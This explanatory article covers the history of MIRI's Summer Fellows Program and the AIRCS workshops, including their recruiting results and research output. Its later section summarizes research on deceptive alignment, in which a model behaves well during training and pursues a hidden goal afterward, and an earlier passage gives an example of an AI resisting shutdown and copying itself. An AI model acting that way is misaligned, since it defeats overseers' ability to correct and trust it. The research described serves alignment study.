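# AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops and the MIRI Summer Fellows Program

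## Background: two organizations and a shortage of researchers

The MIRI Summer Fellows Program and the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops (AIRCS) were free residential programs for people who might work on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. The summer program ran once a year from 2015 to 2019, lasted two to three weeks and drew mainly mathematicians. The AIRCS workshops ran from February 2018 to early 2020, lasted about four days each and drew mainly programmers. Two small nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area ran both programs together. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did mathematical research on AI, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) taught reasoning techniques. Both programs included some of each, and MIRI also used them to look for staff.

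### MIRI and the alignment problem

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For years its staff mostly wrote and spoke about the dangers of machines smarter than people. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to technical research, according to Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that assessed MIRI's work in 2016.

That research was on AI alignment. CFAR and MIRI's 2018 announcement, *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open*, described this as the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what their users want, even once the systems are far more capable than the users. Nate Soares (2015), then MIRI's executive director, gave the example of a very capable system built to carry out whatever plan it predicts will lead soonest to a cure for cancer. The best plan by that standard might have the system kidnap people to experiment on, resist shutdown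 and make backup copies of itself. The cause would be a goal that left out most of what the programmers cared about, not malice.

MIRI's main research approach, called agent foundations, was mathematical work on how an ideal reasoner should reason and decide, done largely without reference to the AI systems of the time. Malo Bourgon (2016), in *2015 in review*, listed its three parts as high reliability, error tolerance, and value specification.

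One of the reliability problems was logical uncertainty. Textbook probability theory handles ignorance about the world, such as how a die will land, but it assumes that the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real machine does. A distant digit of π is fixed, yet a program that has not computed it can only guess, and researchers wanted to know what makes one guess better than another. MIRI's researchers had at least two requirements. First, the probabilities should respect known logical relations. For example, if A is "this computation outputs a 3" and B is "this computation outputs a 7", then P(A) + P(B) should be at most 1, even if nobody can run the computation. Second, the probabilities should respect observed patterns, so a reasoner that has seen enough digits of π should come to expect 3 and 8 equally often, even without a proof. In 2015 the researchers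 found one algorithm that met the first requirement and another that met the second, but the two approaches seemed incompatible. The obvious next step was to find a single algorithm that met both, and by mid-2016 Malo Bourgon reported some progress.

People disagreed about whether any of this would make AI safer. Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisors to review five of MIRI's recent results, and had outside academics review most of the results too. It compared the total output to one to three years' work by an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor. The advisors strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within twenty years. Open Philanthropy called its view of the agenda's relevance tentative. Paul Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these questions longest,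 was also the most optimistic about MIRI. MIRI had predicted in advance that reviewers would be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. One reason it gave anything was that MIRI might increase the supply of technical people interested in the risks of AI, which was also the aim of the joint programs.

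### Few people, and not much money

MIRI's *An Astounding Year*, published in July 2015, estimates that fewer than five people in the world had been working full-time on alignment twelve months earlier. The figure is MIRI's own and depends on what counts as alignment, but nobody at the time described the field as large. Interest then rose quickly. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 brought leading AI researchers together with people worried about long-term risk, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants.

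MIRI had a research team of three and called its shortage of researchers a "talent bottleneck". To address it, MIRI set up a series of six short summer workshops on open problems and, with CFAR, the summer fellows program. By the end of 2015, the team had grown to six.

Hiring was hard partly because MIRI was outside mainstream academia and its problems often fell within no established subfield, so it could not simply recruit graduates of a department that taught the material. Anyone who could do the work had probably learned it from MIRI's papers or staff. Open Philanthropy also found few people with the right background to judge the research, and for one paper it found only one external reviewer.

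MIRI was short of money as well as researchers. In the summer of 2015, Soares warned that MIRI would soon be unable to hire more researchers without new funds. The fundraiser that followed raised about $632,000 from 263 donors, the most MIRI had ever raised in one drive. Yet in late 2016, MIRI still described itself in *MIRI update and fundraising case* as "fairly funding-constrained". Its autumn drive had fallen $160,000 short of its $750,000 goal, though later gifts made up the gap. The larger grant that Open Philanthropy declined to make would have let MIRI take on four to six more full-time researchers, which suggests that MIRI thought it could find at least that many if it had the money to pay them.

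### CFAR and its workshops

CFAR came out of the same circle. Anna Salamon, who led much of its work, left graduate school in philosophy in 2008 to work on AI risk with MIRI, according to her CFAR staff biography. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. In 2011 Salamon volunteered to work out what to do about that, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. Several experimental summer camps followed. Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded CFAR in 2012, according to its own account, quoted in the CFAR entry (2020) at the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can. MIRI gave the new organization substantial early support. Critch later joined MIRI as a research fellow in September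 2015, two months after the first summer program.

CFAR's main product was a residential workshop for the general public, which its staff called the mainline workshop. Participants lived together at a venue for several days, attended classes and tried each technique on problems from their own lives. Instructors and often five or ten volunteers were there to help. Most workshops had around 32 participants, and a few had as many as 60. Timelines Wiki counts nine mainline workshops in 2014 and four in 2015, and CFAR's website claimed 909 alumni by July 2017. The mainline workshop had no special focus on AI. Unlike participants in the free programs with MIRI, those at the mainline workshop paid to attend, and their fees covered part of CFAR's running costs.

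The joint programs used several of CFAR's techniques. Inner simulation means picturing a plan in concrete detail and noticing what one really expects to happen. Someone who imagines the deadline arriving with the report unfinished, and feels no surprise, learns that they don't expect the plan to work. In double crux, two people who disagree each look for a belief that would change their mind if it proved false, and once they find one that matters to both, they argue about that. Focusing, which CFAR took from the psychologist Eugene Gendlin, means paying attention to a vague bodily sense that something is off and trying out words until some fit. Circling is a guided group conversation in which people say what they feel and notice in the moment.

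CFAR taught people to catch "bucket errors", in which a person puts two separate questions in one mental "bucket", so that answering the first seems to settle the second. Someone who decides that God is a poor explanation of the fossil record may feel that their friends' lives are no longer meaningful, though this doesn't follow. CFAR's staff thought that people who began to take AI risk seriously were especially prone to these errors, such as concluding that with so much at stake they could no longer spend any time or money on themselves.

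MIRI could supply a joint program with open problems, researchers who understood them and the prospect of a job, while CFAR could supply instructors, tested classes and experience of running an intensive retreat. Salamon thought the two belonged together because making AI safe was an unsolved research problem. "Nobody, today, has copyable opinions that will get us there", she wrote in 2016, so it was more useful to improve people's thinking than to hand them conclusions. One reader disagreed, writing that general thinking skills count for little next to knowledge of a field, and that if AI safety needed philosophy, it should bring together experts in AI and experts in philosophy, the way medical ethics does.

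### CFAR's turn toward AI safety

That argument appeared in two posts that changed CFAR's public purpose. Until then CFAR had presented itself as "cause-neutral", teaching reasoning to anyone, whatever they meant to use it for. *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* (Salamon, 2016), published on 3 December 2016, announced that it would now focus on AI safety and on the fairly small groups of people working on threats to humanity's survival. Salamon named AI researchers and graduate students, members of the effective altruism movement looking for a career, and people interested in rationality itself. She thought this work suffered more from poor collective reasoning than from a lack of people who endorsed it. When a reader worried about the public workshops, she replied that they would continue, partly because CFAR valued an independent community around rationality and partly because it needed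 the income.

Nine days later, Salamon responded to the complaints in a second post, *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*. Salamon wrote that CFAR would still try to give participants all the information they would want from their own starting point, including information its staff thought misleading, and would introduce them to skilled thinkers whatever those thinkers believed. It would also avoid any method that would work less well if participants knew how it worked. But it would not treat every use of rationality evenly, because it was too small to do so. In a footnote, Salamon admitted having "goofed this up" with Smith and Galef, who had joined in 2012 intending to build a cause-neutral organization.

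Some supporters were not persuaded. A donor who had attended one of the early camps in 2011 wrote that he would probably stop giving. He argued that if CFAR's staff worked and socialized almost entirely with people worried about AI, they would be tempted to discover and teach only the methods of reasoning that led to that worry. He added that progress on AI risk is so hard to measure that nobody could easily tell if the methods were failing. He did not object to a separate line of seminars for AI researchers, which is close to what the summer program already was. Another commenter replied that an openly shared purpose lets staff, supporters and participants make plans that rely on one another. A commenter on *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety* cited a precedent for CFAR's usefulness to the cause, noting that Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn had both attended CFAR workshops before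 they helped to found the Future of Life Institute and bring about the Puerto Rico conference it organized.

How much changed in December 2016 is less clear. Salamon herself had trouble putting it into words. In a discussion started by Zolayvar (2016), *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, she offered "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk" and asked for help wording it better. *What’s going on at CFAR?*, a much later fundraising post, suggests that the link to AI predates the announcement. Its author recalls working on CFAR from 2012, at first at Yudkowsky's suggestion, to give people concerned with AI risk a community where they would feel less alienated.

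Duncan Sabien, who worked full-time at CFAR from October 2015 to October 2018 and ran the mainline workshops for about two of those years, dated the real shift later. In 2021 someone asked online whether CFAR was a funnel into MIRI. Sabien answered that from 2015 to 2018 it mostly was not, judging by total effort, programs or curriculum. The exceptions were particular programs, such as the summer fellows program, and a habit of looking for people at ordinary workshops who might suit MIRI. He said the balance shifted between 2018 and 2020. Some of CFAR's staff started AIRCS as a more or less independent project that borrowed logistical help, and it grew into one of the two or three most important things CFAR did. Sabien was leaving as this happened and said that colleagues who stayed might correct him.

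His account fits what CFAR's staff reported at the time. In December 2019 they said they had spent about half of their workshop days over the past year educating potential alignment researchers. In 2021 Salamon agreed with a reader's guess that CFAR had for some years been about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI, but said this was no longer so. By then CFAR had held hardly any public events since the pandemic began in 2020.

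### The two programs side by side

The length of the summer program varied from year to year. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* page gives the length of an AIRCS workshop as four days, while the announcement of the 2019 summer program gave it as five. CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* describes the summer program's audience.

| | Summer fellows program | AIRCS workshops |
|---|---|---|
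| Years | 2015 to 2019, once a year | February 2018 to early 2020, several a year |
| Length | Three weeks in 2015, 18 days in 2018, about two weeks in 2019 | Four days |
| Audience | Mathematicians and programmers with a serious interest in technical alignment research | Programmers and computer scientists interested in reasoning about AI risk |
| Organizers | CFAR and MIRI; in 2015 CFAR ran it for MIRI | MIRI and CFAR |

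## The first summer programs, 2015 and 2016

### A late idea

According to Timelines Wiki, Anna Salamon announced the first summer program on 28 April 2015, and it ran from 7 to 26 July. MIRI had hired CFAR to find and train mathematically talented people who might do alignment research. When Salamon posted the announcement on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, a reader soon pointed out that most people had probably already made their summer plans. The organizers agreed, calling the program "a last-minute idea", and said they had considered waiting a year but thought it better to get started.

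The organizers also said that nobody could have planned such a program a year earlier, because AI risk had only just become respectable to discuss. One reader doubted this, since most of the people likely to apply must have cared about the subject for years. The organizers replied that many strong mathematicians had become interested only recently, and that some of them had now applied. They added that CFAR, which wanted to appeal to a wide public, could now run a program for MIRI with less harm to its image.

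At first, CFAR planned to hold the program only if it could find at least 14 good participants, which was awkward for anyone who had to choose between applying and taking an internship. Another reader suspected that the best candidates would already have other plans. The organizers, who are the only source on the applicants' quality, replied that both the number and the quality of applications looked good, and later confirmed that the program would go ahead.

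Applicants filled in a two-minute form to sign up for an admissions interview. The organizers looked for mathematical aptitude and knowledge, but set no formal prerequisites and accepted people from any country. The program was free, and people in exceptional financial need could get some or all of their travel paid. The organizers expected some participants to be new to CFAR's techniques, and others to be new to the mathematics or to the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. They planned to have participants teach one another, and to split them into separate sections when their levels were too far apart.

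The stated aim was to improve participants as much as possible in four skills. CFAR and MIRI used the same wording three years later in *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open*. The skills listed there include CFAR's applied rationality techniques, from its introductory workshops and the more advanced ones from its alumni workshops, and epistemic rationality, the skill of forming accurate beliefs, "as applied to the foundations of AI, and other philosophically tricky problems". Logical uncertainty is a fair example of such a problem, because researchers have to decide what makes a guess good before they can prove theorems about it.

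CFAR had to write a lot of new material, and its instructors had to learn new skills to teach it. It prepared by running two small workshops at its office. The first lasted a day and applied the style of thinking in the Sequences to daily life and to hard problems such as threats to humanity's survival. The second spent two days applying it to AI risk. CFAR's staff later said that their teaching had changed because they were trying to produce researchers rather than make ordinary people a little more scientific. They said it helped that the researchers were studying mind-like processes themselves and insisted on building their own models of whatever CFAR was trying to teach.

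CFAR mostly dropped its published goals for 2015 to run the program. Those goals were meant to test whether its teaching could sometimes lead someone to do direct work on an important problem that was short of talent. A summer program that might lead to jobs at MIRI looked like a better test.

### The researchers MIRI hired

MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) credits the 2015 program with identifying one full-time and two part-time researchers for MIRI, but does not name them. MIRI's earlier statements divide the credit differently.

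In September 2015, when Andrew Critch joined its staff, MIRI (2015) announced that it would hire two more full-time researchers, Mihály Bárász and Scott Garrabrant, later that year. It attributed these two hires to its "successful fundraiser and summer workshop series" rather than to the fellows program in particular. The following year, Malo Bourgon said that the six summer workshops and the fellows program had together led directly to both job offers.

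MIRI found people it wanted to hire through the events, and the donations from the fundraiser let it pay them. It is harder to separate the effect of one event from that of another. Garrabrant, for example, proposed a conjecture in decision theory at the first of MIRI's 2015 workshops, which another researcher, Sam Eisenstat, later showed to be false. Garrabrant then worked for MIRI as a research associate before joining full-time in December. MIRI therefore had other chances to notice him, whatever part the fellows program played.

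Bárász had signed on but had not started by late 2016, which may be why MIRI counted only one full-time researcher in its recap. The two part-time researchers are harder to identify. After the fundraiser, MIRI began to pay its research associates, who were based at other institutions and worked part-time on its research problems. It also took on three research interns in 2015. The part-time hires may be among these people, but Bourgon does not say that any of them came through the summer program.

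### "A resounding success"

In December 2015 Pete Michaud, CFAR's new managing director, posted the organization's yearly review and appeal for donations on LessWrong. He quoted Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, who called the summer program "a resounding success". Soares said this was because many participants had gained skills relevant to alignment research and the program had led directly to several hires at MIRI.

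One participant thought this was "a little strong". They did not feel they had gained any new skills, and it was not clear to them that anyone else had. They granted that people had learned about new ideas, used skills they already had, come to accept various positions, and made friends and contacts. In their view, none of this amounted to new skills, and it was more than enough to explain the hires. They called the program an interesting experiment whose results were hard to evaluate.

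Soares replied that he did not claim the program had developed skill in every participant, or even in the median one. He did stand by his claims that it had done a few people a great deal of good and that at least one of the hires would not have happened without it. When another reader asked whether he was judging the program by its top few participants, he said yes, and that he had thought this was obvious. By default, he expected a program like this to nudge a few people slightly toward alignment research. He considered it clearly a resounding success to turn even one very talented person who would not otherwise have become an alignment researcher into one in three weeks. He would have been astonished if half the participants had become researchers.

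This is a reasonable standard for a recruiting program, but the claim in the sentence Michaud quoted, that "many participants gained new skills," is about the group. Soares dropped most of that claim as soon as someone who had been there questioned it.

A mathematician who had taken part in the program's work came to his defense.

This commenter thought the program had produced two excellent new researchers for MIRI, not counting the commenter. Several others were willing to take a job by the end, and the commenter would have voted to hire them if MIRI had had the money and staff to take them on. If this is right, the number of hires understates what the program achieved, because MIRI's budget limited hiring. The commenter added that rich AI companies were trying to set up safety teams and could not find suitable people, so anything that produced a few top researchers for under $100,000 was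 extremely effective. MIRI had paid CFAR $85,000 and also covered the running costs, so the total was probably above $100,000, but the exact figure matters little to the argument.

A critic who had agreed to help look into CFAR's data still found the definition of success peculiar, because CFAR could never attract participants by telling a roomful of people that only one of them would benefit much. Someone else replied that whether a workshop is worth running is a separate question from whether it is easy to sell, which seems right. A free program commissioned by MIRI did not need to satisfy its median participant as a paid workshop did.

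The claim about skills would have been easy enough to test by giving participants one set of formal logic problems on the first day and another on the last. One reader said they would have expected people who practiced formal logic from a textbook to get better at it with or without CFAR. CFAR had devised a provisional measure of participants' "strategic usefulness" before and after its teaching that year, but found it too unwieldy and too socially awkward to use regularly. That leaves the differing impressions of Soares and one participant, neither of which shows what the rest of the group learned.

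Another reader was worried about the abandoned measure for a different reason. They wrote that dropping a measure makes sense if it turns out to measure the wrong thing, but that an organization would also drop one if the results were disappointing. Together with the new interest in sending people to MIRI, the decision looked to them a little too much like a change from "rationality enhancer" to "cult recruitment vehicle", though they allowed that everything might be fine. CFAR's staff apologized for how they had described the measure and rewrote the passage.

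Hires are easier to count than skills, but a count doesn't show who would have joined MIRI without the program. The only evidence on that is Soares's statement that at least one person would not have. He ran MIRI, so he was well placed to know. But MIRI had also commissioned the program, and CFAR was using his praise to raise money. He did not say which hire he meant or how he could tell.

The program can still meet this second standard if the participant's explanation is right. If someone took a job at MIRI because they had met its researchers and liked them, the program still caused the hire. But the explanation raises the question of whether the program needed to last three weeks, because MIRI's short workshops also introduced mathematicians to its staff and its problems, and took much less of everyone's time.

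How valuable a hire seemed depended on one's opinion of MIRI's research. In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave CFAR $1,035,000 over two years, despite doubts about CFAR's management. Its write-up of the grant, *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, describes CFAR's improvements over the previous two years as limited, with the "possible exception" of the 2015 summer program, which Open Philanthropy understood to have been relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI. When it decided on the grant, Open Philanthropy guessed that extra researchers for MIRI might be quite valuable. By the time it published the write-up, it had finished its own assessment of MIRI, and its estimate of their value was "substantially lower", though it was still quite unsure. It also thought the field needed more people with machine learning experience, and worried that CFAR might mainly attract people without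 it.

Open Philanthropy's remark is mild support for the program, but it is only partly independent, because Open Philanthropy had looked into CFAR by talking to Salamon and other contacts in the effective altruism movement. One of the questions Open Philanthropy planned to follow up on later was whether the summer program and similar efforts had led to new hires at MIRI.

### The 2016 program

Despite what Soares said, CFAR's staff felt they had missed a lot of opportunity in 2015, and they planned a second program for the next summer. MIRI opened applications on 28 March, nearly twelve weeks before the start, only about two weeks more notice than in 2015. MIRI's *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016) gives the dates as 19 June to 3 July and describes a "smaller and more focused version" of the first program. Room and board were free, and some participants could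 get help with travel.

The same announcement included an invitation to a separate series of talks and weekend workshops, which MIRI ran with the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford. The series was for scientists who already worked on AI, and it ended two days before the fellows program began. More than 50 people from 25 institutions came, with about 15 present on an average day. Attendees told MIRI afterwards that the series could have used more structure. The fellows program was for newcomers to MIRI's research, and its schedule was much tighter.

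The 2016 program had 14 attendees, including undergraduates, startup founders and assistant professors. If "smaller" referred to the number of people, the 2015 group must have had more than 14, the minimum CFAR had set for it.

The program began with a four-day CFAR retreat, followed by a rest day. Participants then took a two-day course on MIRI's research agenda and spent three days working together on research topics, as at a MIRI research workshop. After another day off, they spent three days on other activities. They practiced forecasting in the style of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for tournaments in which people assign probabilities to future events and are scored on accuracy. They also talked one-on-one with MIRI's researchers, planned future research and collaborations, and discussed "security mindset", the habit of asking how a system could fail or be broken even when it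 seems to work.

That makes 12 working days, including four for CFAR's retreat and five for MIRI's research. The two rest days bring the total to 14. MIRI gives the length as 16 days, and arrival and departure may account for the difference.

In its recap, MIRI acknowledged that the programs had been useful for finding staff, but said their primary purpose was to develop "new problem-solving skills and mathematical intuitions" and give a crash course in its active research. MIRI again put first the kind of benefit that the 2015 participant had doubted and that Soares had been unwilling to claim for the typical participant, and the recap includes no measure of it. In the March announcement, MIRI had also described the program as an intensive research retreat where its staff and possible collaborators could get to know each other, which is closer to what the 2015 participant thought had led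 to the hires.

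## The summer programs of 2017 to 2019: more applicants and research written on site

### From 50 applications to more than 170

The program grew quickly after 2016, when it had 14 attendees. MIRI counted 50 applications for 20 places in 2017, enough for 40% of applicants, and over 170 for 30 places in 2018, enough for fewer than 18%. The program had changed its name to "AI Summer Fellows Program" by the time of MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), and the organizers went back to the old name in 2019.

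The figure of 30 places is higher than the 20 to 24 participants CFAR and MIRI had announced. They may have added places after seeing the applications, which MIRI thought extremely strong. Or the 30 may have been 24 participants plus MIRI's six summer interns, who also attended. In that case, and if the interns did not apply in the ordinary way, outsiders had about a 14% chance at best. All these percentages compare places with applications. The share of applicants who got an offer may have been higher, because some may have turned one down.

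Applicants in 2018 filled in a short form by 20 April, and a member of MIRI's staff interviewed the finalists. A reader of *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open* who was otherwise interested in attending pointed out that the dates, 27 June to 14 July, clashed with three major AI conferences. The organizers replied that academic schedules and staff availability had left them no better dates, and that they would look at the conference calendar the next year. The clash probably kept away some of the people they most needed. Open Philanthropy had already worried that CFAR might mainly attract people without machine learning experience, and people with that experience go to those conferences.

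### Embedded agency

MIRI described the 2018 program as more mathematical than the one in 2017. This may be partly because programmers had their own workshops once AIRCS began in February 2018. The organizers offered crash courses in logical uncertainty, decision theory and reflection (how a reasoner can reason about itself). They also taught technical forecasting about AI, with material like that in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

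Later that year two MIRI researchers, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, gave these topics a common name, embedded agency. The designer of a chess program can treat the player and the game as separate. The program picks a move based on the board, and nothing on the board can copy the program, alter it or predict what it will do. But a machine acting in the real world is a small part of the world it is reasoning about, and its own parts could go wrong. Garrabrant and Demski argued that nobody knew how to define good reasoning and good decisions for a reasoner in that position. They divided the problem into four parts.

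MIRI published Garrabrant's forecast of the year's progress on each part and his later assessment. On his scale, 1 means limited progress, 2 weak to modest, and 3 modest.

| Part of embedded agency | The problem | Forecast for 2018 | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Comparing possible actions when one's own choice is itself a fact about the world | 3 | 2 |
| Embedded world-models | Modeling a world that is larger than the reasoner and contains it | 3 | 1 |
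| Robust delegation | Building a more capable successor that keeps to the same goals | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | Keeping the parts of a system from pursuing goals of their own | 2 | 2 |

The scores cover only what MIRI published. MIRI had begun to keep most of its research private, and more of it ended up private than Garrabrant had expected when he made the forecasts. MIRI warned readers not to treat the scores as a measure of its overall progress.

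### A fixed point exercise

People who wanted to work on these problems often asked Garrabrant what mathematics to study. He suggested taking the introductory class in every subfield, since he had found the later classes much less helpful, or learning enough to understand all the fixed point theorems. He thought the two answers were very similar because the theorems come from all over mathematics.

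A fixed point of a function is an input that the function leaves unchanged, so that f(x) = x. For example, the function that halves a number and adds one has a fixed point at 2, and applying it repeatedly to any other number gives results closer and closer to 2. In November 2018 Garrabrant published three sets of problems on fixed point theorems. In the introduction, *Fixed Point Exercises*, he thanked "many AISFP participants" for testing them and noticing errors. The fellows most likely did this testing that summer.

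In one exercise, the reader has to write a program that applies some function f to its own source code and prints the result. If f reverses text, for example, the program must print its own code backwards. The program can't simply store a complete copy of itself, because that copy would need to contain another copy, and so on forever.

The solution is to store only half of the source code. The program's second half is a list of instructions, and its first half is a line that stores an exact copy of those instructions as text. When the program runs, the instructions put the stored text in quotation marks to rebuild the first half, then add it again without quotation marks to get the second half. The program now has its complete source code and can reverse it, count its letters or do anything else with it.

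Garrabrant wrote the same trick as an equation in *Fixed Point Discussion*. Let g be a program that takes another program x, runs x on x's own code, and applies f to the result:

g(x) = f(x(x))

Nothing prevents anyone from giving g its own code as input. Putting g in place of x gives

g(g) = f(g(g))

so g(g) is a fixed point of f. Sometimes f cannot have a fixed point, as when it turns "true" into "false" and "false" into "true". Then whatever assumption made it possible to build g must be wrong. Another exercise in the set uses this to show that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop running.

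This matters for embedded agency because a machine that plans its own future has to reason about itself, and it isn't obvious that it can do so without an endless regress. The exercise shows that a program can have a complete description of itself. A later exercise, on Löb's theorem, shows a limit on self-reasoning. If a system of arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" about some statement, then it can also prove the statement itself. A reasoner that fully trusted its own proofs could prove that conditional about every statement, so it could prove every statement, including false ones.

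An AI system that acts only on what it can prove would struggle to approve even a successor that reasons exactly as it does, because it can't prove that the successor's proofs are reliable. MIRI's researchers called this the Löbian obstacle to self-trust, and they called the search for a way around it the tiling problem. MIRI's 2018 interns spent much of their summer on the tiling problem.

The problems needed little more than a first course in each subject, though that was still a lot for some readers. One reader, a decent programmer with basic algebra and statistics, asked how long it would take before they could follow a technical MIRI paper. Someone else replied that they had been in the same position at the start of the year and could now work through MIRI's long paper on logical uncertainty.

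### The first writing day

On 10 July 2018, four days before the program ended, everyone there had a full day to write posts for the AI Alignment Forum, a new technical research site run by LessWrong's developers. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) lists the 28 resulting posts, by 24 authors.

Garrabrant, Demski and Daniel Filan, who all already worked in the field, each wrote a post. Filan was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research center in Berkeley. He told CHAI (2018) that he had spent the program discussing alignment problems with MIRI's researchers and people early in their careers. His post was about how to work out what algorithm a trained neural network implements.

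Many of the others wrote about probability and decision theory. Readers gave their highest score to Garrabrant's *Bayesian Probability is for things that are Space-like Separated from You*. He proposed that ordinary probabilities suit things a reasoner neither observes nor influences. Someone can reasonably put a 30% chance on rain tomorrow, but it is much stranger to put a 30% chance on a decision they are still making, because the number might affect the decision. This is another example of the embedded agency problem, in which a theory designed for an observer outside the world starts to fail when the observer is inside it.

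Joar Skalse, one of the newcomers, argued that two agents can have the same source code and still pursue different goals. For example, if two copies of a program are each written to increase the balance of its own bank account, one will work to move money into the first account and the other will work to move it out. To tell what a system will try to bring about, one would therefore need to know where it is in the world as well as read its code.

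In one of the posts that MIRI singled out, a user called steven0461 argued that a machine can't learn values by watching people who haven't discovered those values yet. A machine that had learned its values by watching people in 1700, for example, would have learned to tolerate slavery. This is an objection to a popular approach to alignment, in which a machine works out what people want from what they do.

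Participants wrote these short posts in a day, and MIRI described its public results that year as interesting but not groundbreaking. Still, the posts are better evidence than anyone had from 2015, when the organizers based their claims about new skills on impressions. Anyone could read the posts and judge whether the participants were thinking well about alignment. Readers couldn't tell how much of that the program had taught them, since nobody had asked the same people to write on the first day.

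### "Risks from Learned Optimization"

The best-known work to come out of the summer programs is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which Evan Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues published in June 2019. Hubinger was a student at Harvey Mudd College who had met some of MIRI's staff at an effective altruism conference. They invited him to do a programming internship, and he attended the summer program during the internship. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*, he recalled hearing people at the program talk about "optimization daemons". They worried that a model trained for one goal could actually be trying to do something else. Hubinger and several other participants decided to investigate the problem, which led to the paper.

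Four of the paper's five authors, Hubinger, Skalse, Vladimir Mikulik and Garrabrant, also wrote posts on the 2018 writing day. Hubinger's post was about a branch of logic used in programming languages. Another post, on when "misaligned subagents" can arise inside a system that sorts data into categories, was closer to the paper's subject.

Training a machine learning model means adjusting it repeatedly so that it scores better on a set of examples. The finished model may be little more than a collection of rules of thumb, but it may also search through possible plans and choose whichever best meets some criterion. The paper calls a model that does this a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek prefix that Hubinger gives as the opposite of "meta". The criterion it uses is its own objective, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on. Making the two match is the inner alignment problem.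 Choosing a training objective that reflects what people really want is a separate problem, called outer alignment.

In 2021, Filan interviewed Hubinger about the paper on his own podcast, AXRP, where Hubinger explained the idea with mazes. Suppose developers train a model on small mazes, rewarding it for reaching the end, and every maze has a green arrow at the end. They then give it larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. A model that learned to reach the end will still do so, but one that learned to reach the arrow will go there instead, just as skillfully. Nobody could have told the two models apart by watching them during training, because they behaved identically.

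In the worst case, which the paper calls deceptive alignment, the model understands that it is in training. Its goal is to reach the arrow, but it knows that training will change it if it goes there. So it heads for the end of the maze until training is over, then goes to the arrow.

Filan asked why developers couldn't train a model on the same kinds of situations it would meet in use. Hubinger answered that a model will always meet something new because the world keeps changing, even if only the date does. Developers can keep training the model after each mistake, but this doesn't help if a single mistake is too serious to recover from. Filan also asked why the paper defined an optimizer by what happens inside the model, when training mostly selects for behavior. Hubinger used the maze to explain that if two models behave identically in training but differently later, only a difference inside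 them can explain why.

In the table above, subsystem alignment is the only part of embedded agency in which progress matched Garrabrant's forecast, and MIRI attributed this largely to the paper. The paper was also important to Hubinger, who went on to work with Paul Christiano at OpenAI and then returned to MIRI as a researcher. He later moved to the AI company Anthropic, where he led a team that tests the company's alignment methods. His work there, the subject of AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), includes experiments in which researchers train language models to hide bad behavior and then see whether safety training removes it. These experiments let researchers test deceptive alignment, which the 2019 paper had raised as a theoretical possibility.

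The program was only partly responsible for the paper, since Hubinger was already an intern at MIRI, people there were already discussing the idea, and Garrabrant was on the staff. But the other three authors worked outside MIRI, and Hubinger says he wrote the paper with people who were at the program. MIRI thought the 2018 program had been better than earlier ones at starting lasting collaborations, both among participants and between participants and MIRI staff, and this paper is a good example of both.

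The paper is also a slightly odd success for a program that had become more mathematical, because it is about neural networks, the kind of system that Open Philanthropy's advisors thought MIRI's research was least likely to help with. Hubinger described his views as quite different from those of many of his colleagues, who thought that scaled-up machine learning was very unlikely to be safe and that researchers should look for another way to build AI. He agreed that inner alignment was the main obstacle but thought researchers could probably overcome it within machine learning.

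### Two weeks in Bodega Bay

The 2019 program ran from 9 to 24 August at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, California. Applications closed on 31 March, and the organizers interviewed finalists in the first half of April. According to CFAR, 31 mathematicians, programmers and researchers took part. Participants had to be able to stay on site for the whole program, with no major appointments in other cities and no big deadlines just afterwards.

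The organizers again had four aims for participants. CFAR wanted them to understand human thinking well enough to allow for their own biases. It also wanted them to get better at "deconfusion", which means noticing where an argument doesn't connect and asking why anyone believes its conclusion, especially in arguments about the future of AI. Participants were also meant to learn what the leading researchers disagreed about and how to judge proposals for making AI safe. Finally, they were to practice finding good questions, making progress on them, and sharing the results in talks and papers. Compared with 2018, these aims focused less on particular topics such as forecasting and more on finding one's way around a field whose experts disagree.

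The program began with an overview of CFAR's techniques and a broad introduction to MIRI's view of AI safety, followed by several days of research with MIRI's staff. Participants practiced double crux and other ways of talking through a disagreement, and spent part of the time on whatever interested or confused them. According to a comment under the announcement, *MIRI Summer Fellows Program*, written for people choosing between the two programs, this one put more weight on mathematics and suited those interested in embedded agency.

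Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch both came to talk about their research plans. Christiano had done the most to develop the main alternative to MIRI's view and was its best-known advocate. He favored starting from existing machine learning and trying to make it safe, an approach that many people at MIRI expected to fail. In this case at least, CFAR kept Salamon's 2016 promise to introduce its participants to skilled thinkers whatever those thinkers believed.

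MIRI's *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019) calls the program "very successful". The only result it mentions is the second writing day.

### The second writing day

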